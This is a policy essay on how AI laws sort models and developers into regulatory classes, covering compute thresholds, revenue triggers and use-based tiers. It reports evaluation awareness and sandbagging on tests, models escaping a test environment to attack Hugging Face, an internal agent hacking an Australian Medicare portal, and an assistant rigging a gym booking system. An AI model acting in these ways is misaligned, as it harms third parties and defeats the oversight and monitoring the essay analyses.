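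Models may also notice that someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

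A model may behave well on a test of conduct because it detects signs of a test, in which case the result doesn't predict how it will behave at work. To mislead a test of capability, a model would have to underperform on purpose, which is a more demanding form of deception. Developers have a partial defence against this, since they can train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. This check is harder to use for honesty, because a model trained to pass an honesty test may only have learned to recognise the test.

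Defenders of capability tiers can accept most of these problems and still prefer the tiers. Uncertain measurements are a reason for a safety margin, such as Anthropic's practice of treating a model as above CB-1 when in doubt. But a margin works only if the consequences of mistakenly placing a model above a threshold are tolerable. Treating a model as above CB-1 means that some biologists temporarily can't get answers. The same caution would be far more disruptive at a threshold that stopped a release altogether, and the higher thresholds are also where the tests are weakest and the pressure to interpret them generously is greatest.

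## Is a numerical cut-off such as 10^25 operations arbitrary?

A regulator who doubts the tests for dangerous abilities can use a simpler measure. The EU's legislators chose the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They presume that a model belongs in their systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

People who call this number arbitrary may be objecting to the use of operations as the scale, or only to drawing the line at 10^25 instead of 8 × 10^24 or 10^26. The second objection is much older than AI, and philosophers and lawyers have a fairly good answer to it.

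### Heaps, dogs and birthdays

A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if that is always true, removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain that is still a heap. Ancient writers credited this paradox to Eubulides of Miletus, and it affects any word without a sharp boundary, including "adult" and "advanced model".

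Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Timothy Williamson holds that one particular grain does make the difference, although nobody can find out which. Kit Fine and other supervaluationists hold that our use of "heap" allows many equally good sharp definitions. Each definition puts the cut-off at a different grain, so no grain is the cut-off under all of them.

Fine's account suits legislators, who have to pick one sharp definition out of many. It also explains how a cut-off can be wrong even though no single cut-off is the correct one. For example, someone who defined a heap as at least fifty million grains would be misusing the word.

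Firms can also use the paradox in lobbying. A firm slightly above a threshold can truthfully argue that raising it by 5 per cent would make no noticeable difference to anyone's safety, but fifteen such increases would double the threshold.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs so that customers can eat in peace. The ban keeps out some dogs that would have slept under the table, and lets in customers who shout. Schauer argues that every rule is over-inclusive and under-inclusive in this way. If the doorman could admit any dog that seemed quiet, the ban would add nothing to the instruction to keep the place peaceful. The restaurant may still do better with the ban, because doormen misjudge dogs. If the ban gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and the doorman would get 15 wrong, the ban is the better choice, even though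 its 10 errors are easy to point out.

This defence fails if the rule makes more mistakes than the available assessors would, unless the rule is much cheaper or more predictable.

Adrian Vermeule argues in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* that it can be rational for an agency to just pick a figure when it has good reasons to decide and to stay within a certain range, but no reason to prefer one point in the range to its neighbours. A court that insists on a reason for the exact figure will get either no decision or a made-up reason. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took a similar view in 1928, dissenting in a case about a Kentucky tax that applied only to longer-term mortgages. He would have upheld a legislature's line unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark".

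A crude number can be fairer than a finer judgement when nobody can trust the people who would make it. Voting ages are an example. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, and Austria lowered its from 18 to 16 in 2007. People don't gain political judgement at a set age, and some 15-year-olds have more of it than some adults. A state could assess each person's competence instead, but Southern states in the US tried something similar with literacy tests, which officials used to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress stopped them in 1965.

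Speed limits are easier to defend, because speed itself causes the harm. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of dying is about 10 per cent if a car hits them at 37 kilometres an hour, and about 50 per cent at 68. The risk rises smoothly between those speeds, but the estimates are enough to rule out a limit of 100 in a town centre. Age, by contrast, is only a proxy for the maturity that legislators care about.

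A threshold for training computation is more like a minimum age than a speed limit, because computation, like age, is not itself harmful. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore defensible if training computation is a good enough proxy for dangerous capability and if that figure falls within the range of thresholds that this relationship supports.

### Counting operations

To train a language model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Engineers call one of these a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. For ordinary language models there is a handy approximation:

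training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. Developers can also calculate the total from the hardware they use. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

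The AI Act uses the cumulative figure. According to its preamble, this includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a lower threshold, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission judged that it could not precisely list the tasks such a model must perform, so its "indicative criterion" is training compute above 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The compute figure is meant to match a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the approximation above, such a model would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, so many models of that size will fall below the threshold.

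The Commission first proposed a different figure and changed it after a consultation. Its original examples included several models below 10^23, but these turned out to be research models from universities and non-profits, and it decided that they did not represent the models the law was meant to cover. This is a modest reason for choosing a particular region of the scale.

Both lines allow exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations, and a model below 10^23 can qualify in exceptional cases. At 10^25 the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The developer can't avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of meeting the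 duties. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25. The law can therefore correct both of Schauer's errors, but this brings back some of the individual judgement that a number was supposed to avoid.

### Why count training and not something else?

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model is trained. A developer has to reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total number of operations before starting. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. No capability test can give a result that early. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use such thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, though imperfectly.

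Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for the measure. They argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, is a single quantity, and can be checked by outsiders. They compare it with direct estimates of risk, capability tests, the number of parameters, the amount of data, and "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. They defend the count only as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should look at. They want the developer's obligations to depend on tests and risk assessments.

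In a paper from the same year, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She gives the example of Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, was trained with about a fifth of the computation. She also points out that developers can greatly improve a finished model with techniques that add almost nothing to the operation count. If regulators must use compute, she wants thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

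*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order arbitrary, noting that models such as GPT-4, at an estimated 2.2 × 10^25, fell below it but were already capable enough for harmful uses. This is a good objection to setting the threshold at 10^26, but not to counting operations, since the EU's threshold of 10^25 covers the same models. The paper also points out that developers with little hardware can train efficiently, which does count against using operations as the measure.

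Hooker's view is closer to Heim and Koessler's than their titles suggest. They all call compute an imperfect proxy and want regulators to update it. They disagree about how often a filter can be wrong and still be useful, which depends partly on what happens to the models it lets through.

### Three ways the measure has weakened

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. If the trend continued, the compute needed has halved four and a half times in the three years since, a factor of about 23, and a developer could now match a 10^25 model of 2023 with around 4 × 10^23 operations. The estimate is based on tests of predicting text, and nobody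 knows how well it carries over to dangerous skills, but there is little doubt that the compute needed is falling.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the operations. The AI Act's definition would count the operations used to generate the answers, but it doesn't clearly count the far larger number used to train the teacher, especially if the teacher was another company's model.

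The third is the computation a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its GPT-4o model solved 13 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that o1, which reasons at length before answering, solved 83 per cent. The longer reasoning takes extra operations for every question, and the training total leaves them out. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, but has given up doing so for reasoning models.

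The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's line. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made from V3 with comparatively little further training. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, where o1 scored 79.2. Epoch AI thinks o1 was above the line, so two models with nearly the same ability at mathematics were probably in different classes.

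R1 is nearly two years old, and today's best model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations is presumably much better. It is hard to say which model that is, because most leading developers don't publish how many operations they used in training.

The count still has some use as a filter, because among models from the same year, one with a hundred times the training compute is nearly always more capable. But a regulator can infer little from a twofold or threefold difference, and many models are within a factor of three of the cut-off.

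### How many models are above the line?

In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It believed another 22 were below the line but could not confidently rule them out. Outsiders therefore cannot always tell whether a model is above the line.

The uncertainty is large even for the models on the list. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose true totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the 10^25 cut-off. The same method produced the estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and an average error could mean that either model is actually below the cut-off. The method also assumes that compute predicts capability, so its estimates can't be used as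 evidence for that.

So two officials with access to a developer's records would agree almost perfectly, though two outsiders often would not. This partly supports an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk reported in November 2026. In it, three organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute.

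The number of models above 10^25 operations is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that there were 23 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 then known. Its median forecast multiplies the total by 1.96, 1.71, 1.52 and 1.41 in the following four years, which gives about 45, 77, 117 and 165. On that forecast, there are now more than three times as many as two years ago. By the end of 2028, there could be as many as 306.

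### Up or down?

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as passed, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without new legislation. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

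The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on press reports of an internal note. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, so officials planned to reconsider the number before the risk it is supposed to measure. By April the Commission had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the threshold outdated and expected tens of models to pass it within months.

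No change seems to have followed. The 10^25 threshold was apparently still in place when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which reports on the panel's 23 November meeting, does not include the threshold among the panel's first subjects, which are evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

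Those who want the threshold raised point out that 10^25 operations was just below what the world's best models used in 2023 and is now about a hundredth of what the largest use. The European Commission also reads the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities to mean a level that changes over time, and on that reading the threshold should rise as the leading models advance.

But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the regulator is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon. If models trained with 10^25 operations could do that in 2026, models trained with a few times 10^24 will be able to do it in 2027. People who call 10^25 out of date may therefore want it raised or lowered. Which is right depends on whether the class is meant for the strongest models or the dangerous ones, and the Act's drafters never quite settled that.

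A similar argument began in the United States in late 2026. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes federal legislation covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. On 30 November David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cut-off at 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that the cut-off is about one-hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models, and that its costs would fall hardest on small firms, which would favour the big laboratories.

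The second half of his objection barely applies to Anthropic's June text, since a small firm would not meet the money test whatever it trained. The first half is stronger if the aim is to regulate the leaders. Anthropic would presumably give the answer above, because it expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense.

### Fixed, indexed and relative lines

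Fixed income tax brackets have the same problem. When wages rise with inflation, people move into higher brackets without being any richer, so many governments index the brackets to prices. A regulator could likewise raise a compute threshold by a set percentage each year, or define it relative to the field, for instance as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In its database, Epoch AI uses a fixed line for "large-scale" models, which are those trained with more than 10^23 operations, and a relative line for "frontier" models, which are those in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

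A simple example shows how differently these lines behave. Suppose the largest training run uses 6 × 10^25 operations in the first year and grows fourfold every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates slightly faster growth, of 4.6 times a year. Suppose also that each year's new models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, with ten of them within a factor of ten of the largest, ten more within the next factor of ten, and so on. If models stay on the market, and the current line applies to old and new ones alike, the class contains:

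| Line | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 8 | 22 | 42 | 68 |
| Indexed: starts at 10^25 and doubles yearly | 8 | 16 | 24 | 33 |
| Relative: more than a tenth of the largest run | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Relative: the ten largest models | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The class defined by a fixed cut-off grows by more each year, because more of each year's new models exceed the cut-off and none ever leave the class. Doubling the cut-off slows this growth but doesn't stop it, since the largest runs grow faster. Under the one-tenth rule, ten new models qualify each year and only four of the previous year's still do.

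Actual forecasts follow the same pattern. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, but only 11 new models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Its estimate of how many models will pass 10^26 by 2030 ranges from 61 in its conservative scenario to 528 in its aggressive one.

The bottom two rows of the table would suit an agency with forty inspectors, but they are harder on developers. A firm planning a training run can calculate its total operations and compare that number with 10^25, but it can't know whether it will be in the top ten, because that depends on what its rivals are training in secret. A competitor's release could also increase the firm's duties overnight, even though its own model's risk hasn't changed.

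Indexing is more predictable, but it requires guessing how fast training runs will grow. A cut-off that rose fourfold a year would hold the class in the example at about ten models. If training runs then stopped growing, the cut-off would exceed the largest of them within two years, and the class would be empty however dangerous its former members were. A regulator who wanted to track a fixed level of danger could index the cut-off to algorithmic progress instead, but would have to lower it by nearly two-thirds a year, and it would soon cover university projects.

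The European Commission combines a fixed threshold with a relative test. A developer whose model is above 10^25 operations can argue that it should be removed from the class because it is far behind the most advanced models. In judging such arguments, the Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold as well as its benchmark scores. A model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations now has a reasonable case, and the Commission can remove it without amending the rules. That would be a tolerable way to run an ageing threshold if few developers applied. But with 77 models in the class and the leaders a hundred times above the threshold, most developers might apply, and officials would again have to judge models one at a time.

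## Which harms does each kind of category miss, and can they be combined?

The EU's use-based and capability-based classes depend little on who the developer is. California added a condition about the developer in 2025, and some policy writers want laws to classify developers first.

Each approach covers some harms that the others miss. A miss can have three causes:

- The unit is wrong if a scheme sorts models, for example, when the danger comes from what an employer does with one.
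- The proxy is wrong if a scheme sorts the right things by a feature that doesn't follow the danger.
- The moment is wrong if the right things are in the class but their duties start too late.

### Classifying the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes putting duties on the few companies that build the most advanced AI, whichever models they release. Its sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a bank that spent $2 billion on fraud detection would not be covered.

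They agree with critics who call compute a weakening proxy, and add that it is hard to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, so lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated operations count twice. They also have to decide when training ends if a model keeps learning after release. Two states could set different rules, so that the same model falls under only one of their laws. The EU and California already differ slightly, because the EU's count includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention.

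A class defined by dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to test for those abilities. That would be a serious loss, because most of what the public knows about the newest models comes from developers' own tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, although none would reach a compute threshold.

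They compare AI with banking and medicines. US law regulates medicines mostly product by product, because a tablet rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banks is convincing for a model that a developer runs on its own servers, since the developer keeps updating and monitoring it, but a model that anyone can download is more like a tablet.

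If a rule classifies developers rather than models, regulators also don't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or running.

### What US laws and agreements cover

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025 and covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's and, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, the same as in President Biden's rescinded order.

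Every developer above that line must publish basic facts when it releases a model, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. If the developer and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

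California's scheme combines a model's size with its developer's revenue. The revenue can come from any source, so an oil company that trained a large enough model would be a large frontier developer. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue would not be one, whatever it trained, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it.

New York and Illinois have followed California. The governor of Illinois signed a law in July modelled on those of the other two states (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed these three states as the ones with such laws.

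Congress could override state AI laws. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) describes a June draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and also override state laws. Neither draft seems to have passed by early December.

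The states have prepared for a federal law by letting their agencies accept federal rules that are at least as strict as their own. Developers could then choose to follow the federal rule instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). This option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but it also covers safety frameworks and audits in Illinois.

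California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check if it does.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 uses the simplest trigger, a list of companies. They are Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

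A list of six names passes the test of agreement because nobody can disagree about who is on it. But DeepSeek isn't on it, and a new developer would not join it by training a dangerous model. The list works for a political agreement between the parties involved, but a law would need a rule for adding names. The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, and an article in Lawfare describes one way to do this. Every frontier developer would have to follow the rules of an industry body, which would enforce them under the supervision of a government agency.

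### Four harms

Four cases show where the approaches differ. The first two are hypothetical, and the others have happened.

| Harm | Use-based tier | Capability-based tier | Developer-based tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model ranks job applicants unfairly | Covers it before sale | Misses it (wrong unit) | Misses it (wrong proxy) |
| Someone plans an attack with a model that anyone can download | Misses it (wrong proxy) | Covers it before release, if tests reveal the ability | Covers it before release if the developer is large; otherwise misses it (wrong proxy) |
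| A model does harm while only its developer is using it | Misses it unless the internal use is on the list (wrong unit) | Misses it if duties start at release (wrong moment) | Covers it from training onwards |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | Misses it (wrong proxy) | Misses it if duties start at release (wrong moment) | Covers the company throughout, but its duties may not help |

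A small firm's CV-ranking tool is the strongest example in favor of use-based classes. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to meet their requirements before it sells the tool. A capability tier misses the tool because the underlying model is weak, and even a strong model would be in the tier for reasons unrelated to hiring. A developer tier misses it because a company's research budget doesn't show whether its product treats applicants fairly.

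Legislators can still draw a use-based class too widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill's definition of a decision included small steps towards one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

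The declared use of the downloadable model is a poor guide to what strangers do with it. Criminal law covers the attacker's use, but often only after the planning has started. A capability tier can cover the model before release, but only if the tier is based on tests, because a small distilled model can fall below a threshold based on the number of computing operations.

### Models that nobody outside has bought

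The third case has already happened. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, a group of the company's models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) adds that the group included an internal prototype.

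A list of uses is little help here, because the models were doing a benchmark test and the danger came from how OpenAI had contained them. A capability tier could help if its duties began once the model was trained, but many duties start later. California's law, for instance, requires developers to publish their reports when they "deploy" a model, defined as making it available to a third party. The prototype might never have been deployed.

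The duty to send California summaries of internal risks starts early enough and is one of the clearest advantages of classifying the developer. But it covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore comply fully without mentioning the risk of a smaller break-in.

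### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's research team had asked it to do online research into public spending on medicine, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

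Few legislators would list research into public spending as a high-risk use. The task was a poor guide to what the agent would do to complete it. Less serious cases follow the same pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, describes a case in which a customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and took another customer off a waiting list.

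A tier for skill at breaking into computers might have covered the Medicare agent, if OpenAI had been required to apply the tier's safeguards to its own researchers' tools. A class based on the developer would have covered OpenAI before the agent started, because the company's revenue is far above California's $500 million threshold and it has presumably trained models with more than 10^26 operations.

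Yet SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach. A critical safety incident has to involve death, injury, a catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The published accounts of the breach describe none of these.

A wider definition would have helped only a little. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed the Australian agency 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. A 15-day deadline would have produced a report about two weeks earlier, but under SB 53 it would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to the Australian government.

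### Does risk follow money?

Developer-based triggers depend on revenue, spending or reputation, none of which is dangerous in itself. They could miss a small company whose model helps people make weapons, yet cover a very rich one whose products pose little risk. California's legislators acknowledged the first problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

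Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that if dangerous abilities spread, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary, though not sufficient. The most advanced models will have some risks that weaker ones lack, such as sophisticated deception during training, and governments need to learn about these first. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of the best models.

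The reply works for dangers that appear first at the largest companies, because regulating those companies gives everyone else some warning, though it may be short. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current performance in a little over two years. A government that regulates only the largest developers would have about that long to prepare for the same abilities elsewhere, or less if distillation speeds this up.

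A spending trigger shares some of the weakness of a compute trigger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the older method of training ever larger models required huge amounts of scarce resources, so governments could see which companies were doing it. If progress comes to depend more on clever methods than on scale, spending will become a less reliable guide. It should lose reliability more slowly than a count of operations, because a research budget includes experiments, staff and new training methods as well as the final training run.

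### Ways to join triggers

A legislature can use more than one trigger. The EU runs its use-based and general-purpose schemes side by side. If a CV-ranking tool is built on a very capable model, its seller has to meet the high-risk requirements and the model's developer has to manage systemic risks. A weak CV-ranking tool falls only under the use-based scheme, so nobody has to test whether it could help with weapons. Parallel schemes add paperwork for a company subject to both, and they depend on developers and sellers passing each other information.

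An "and" condition puts a company in the class only if it meets every test. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics pointed out that falling costs would bring in ever more developers, so legislators added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. With an "or" condition, meeting one test is enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering a company that spends a certain amount on either compute or research as a whole. Anthropic's federal proposal combines the two forms by requiring a compute threshold and either high revenue or high research spending.

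Suppose that 100 models are dangerous and 1,000 are harmless. A compute trigger covers 80 of the dangerous models and 100 of the harmless ones. A spending trigger covers the same number of each, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the compute trigger.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 100) | Harmless models covered (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 80 | 100 |
| Compute and spending | 64 | 10 |
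| Compute or spending | 96 | 190 |

Under the "and" rule, 64 of the 74 models in the class are dangerous, so inspectors waste little time, but the class leaves out 36 dangerous models. Under the "or" rule, the class leaves out only 4 dangerous models, but two-thirds of the models in it are harmless.

Real triggers tend to make related mistakes. Companies that spend a lot also tend to use a lot of compute, and a cheap distilled model is likely to escape both tests. Combining compute with spending therefore changes less than the table suggests, whether a system must meet one test or both. Combining triggers that miss different systems is more useful. A list of uses covers the weak CV-ranking tool that a compute threshold misses, and a capability test covers the downloadable model that a list of uses misses. Requiring both triggers in such a pair would exempt these systems. It would also make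 the rule easier to avoid, because a company would only need to stay below one limit.

The choice between "and" and "or" depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to include a harmless one, and this varies with the duty. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, whereas an unnecessary audit or delayed release can be very expensive for the developer. So it makes sense to use the wider "or" rule for reporting and the narrower "and" rule for heavier duties. In the example, the "or" rule would bring in reports on 96 dangerous models, and the "and" rule would apply heavier duties to 64 of them. Regulators could use the reports to find some of the other 32 and move them into the heavier class, if the law allows it.

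California's law has this structure, with compute as the wide trigger and compute plus revenue as the narrow one. But its lighter tier produces little evidence. The state learns almost nothing about danger from a release date and a list of supported languages, and it may receive few incident reports because the law defines a reportable incident so narrowly. Developers may report incidents involving smaller models, but they don't have to.

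### Matching duties to dangers

A classification that combines triggers can put every company in the right class and still fail if the class carries the wrong duties. OpenAI's situation in June 2026 is a nearly pure example, because its classification was hardly in doubt and the main question was what the law required of it.

Different facts about the same model call for different duties. If a general-purpose model can help a novice make a pathogen, its developer needs to protect it from theft and filter dangerous requests, even if all its paying customers use it for harmless work. If a recruiter uses the model to rank applicants, someone has to test the ranking for bias, and the tool's seller is better placed to do that than the model's developer. If the developer runs agents on the internet for its own research, it needs to monitor them. Regulators can get this mix of duties by attaching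 each one to the fact that makes it necessary, but not by moving the model from one tier to another.

In the Medicare case, the most useful duty would have been to monitor agents while they run. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security, who thought the main lesson was how long the breach had gone unnoticed. He warned that companies using agents should assume they can't see such behaviour without dedicated monitoring. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires might show that the monitoring was missing, but only if it covered internal research as well as released models.

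Some duties don't need a tier. A law could require any company whose AI agent breaks into somebody else's computer to tell the owner within three days of finding out. The event would trigger the duty, so it would apply equally to OpenAI and to a start-up with four employees. General law already works somewhat like this, since a company can be sued whatever tier its models are in. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

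But an event can't trigger a duty to prevent it, because monitoring has to be in place before an agent misbehaves. Somebody has to decide which companies must pay for that monitoring. Requiring it of every business that uses an AI agent would be excessive, while requiring it only of companies with $500 million in revenue would leave out some that run equally capable agents. It might be better to require it of companies that run agents with open access to the internet and without the safeguards of a public product. This would base the duty on an activity, which an inspector could check from the company's own records.

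## How do firms respond to category boundaries, and which boundaries resist gaming?

If a company's duties depend on an activity, the company can give up the activity, describe it differently, or change what its records show about it. Regulators hope for the first. Most AI laws are too new to show how often companies will do that, but economists have long studied how carmakers, employers and hospitals behave near legal boundaries.

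### Three ways out of a class

A law might put heavy duties on any employer whose CV-ranking tool rejects more than 1,000 applicants a year before a person has read their applications. An employer whose tool rejects 1,200 could have recruiters read more of the applications, which lowers the risk because a person can catch some of the tool's mistakes. It could instead call the rejections "deferrals" and never return to them, which only relabels the product. Or it could split its hiring between two subsidiaries whose tools reject 600 applicants each, which lowers the measured value but changes nothing for the applicants.

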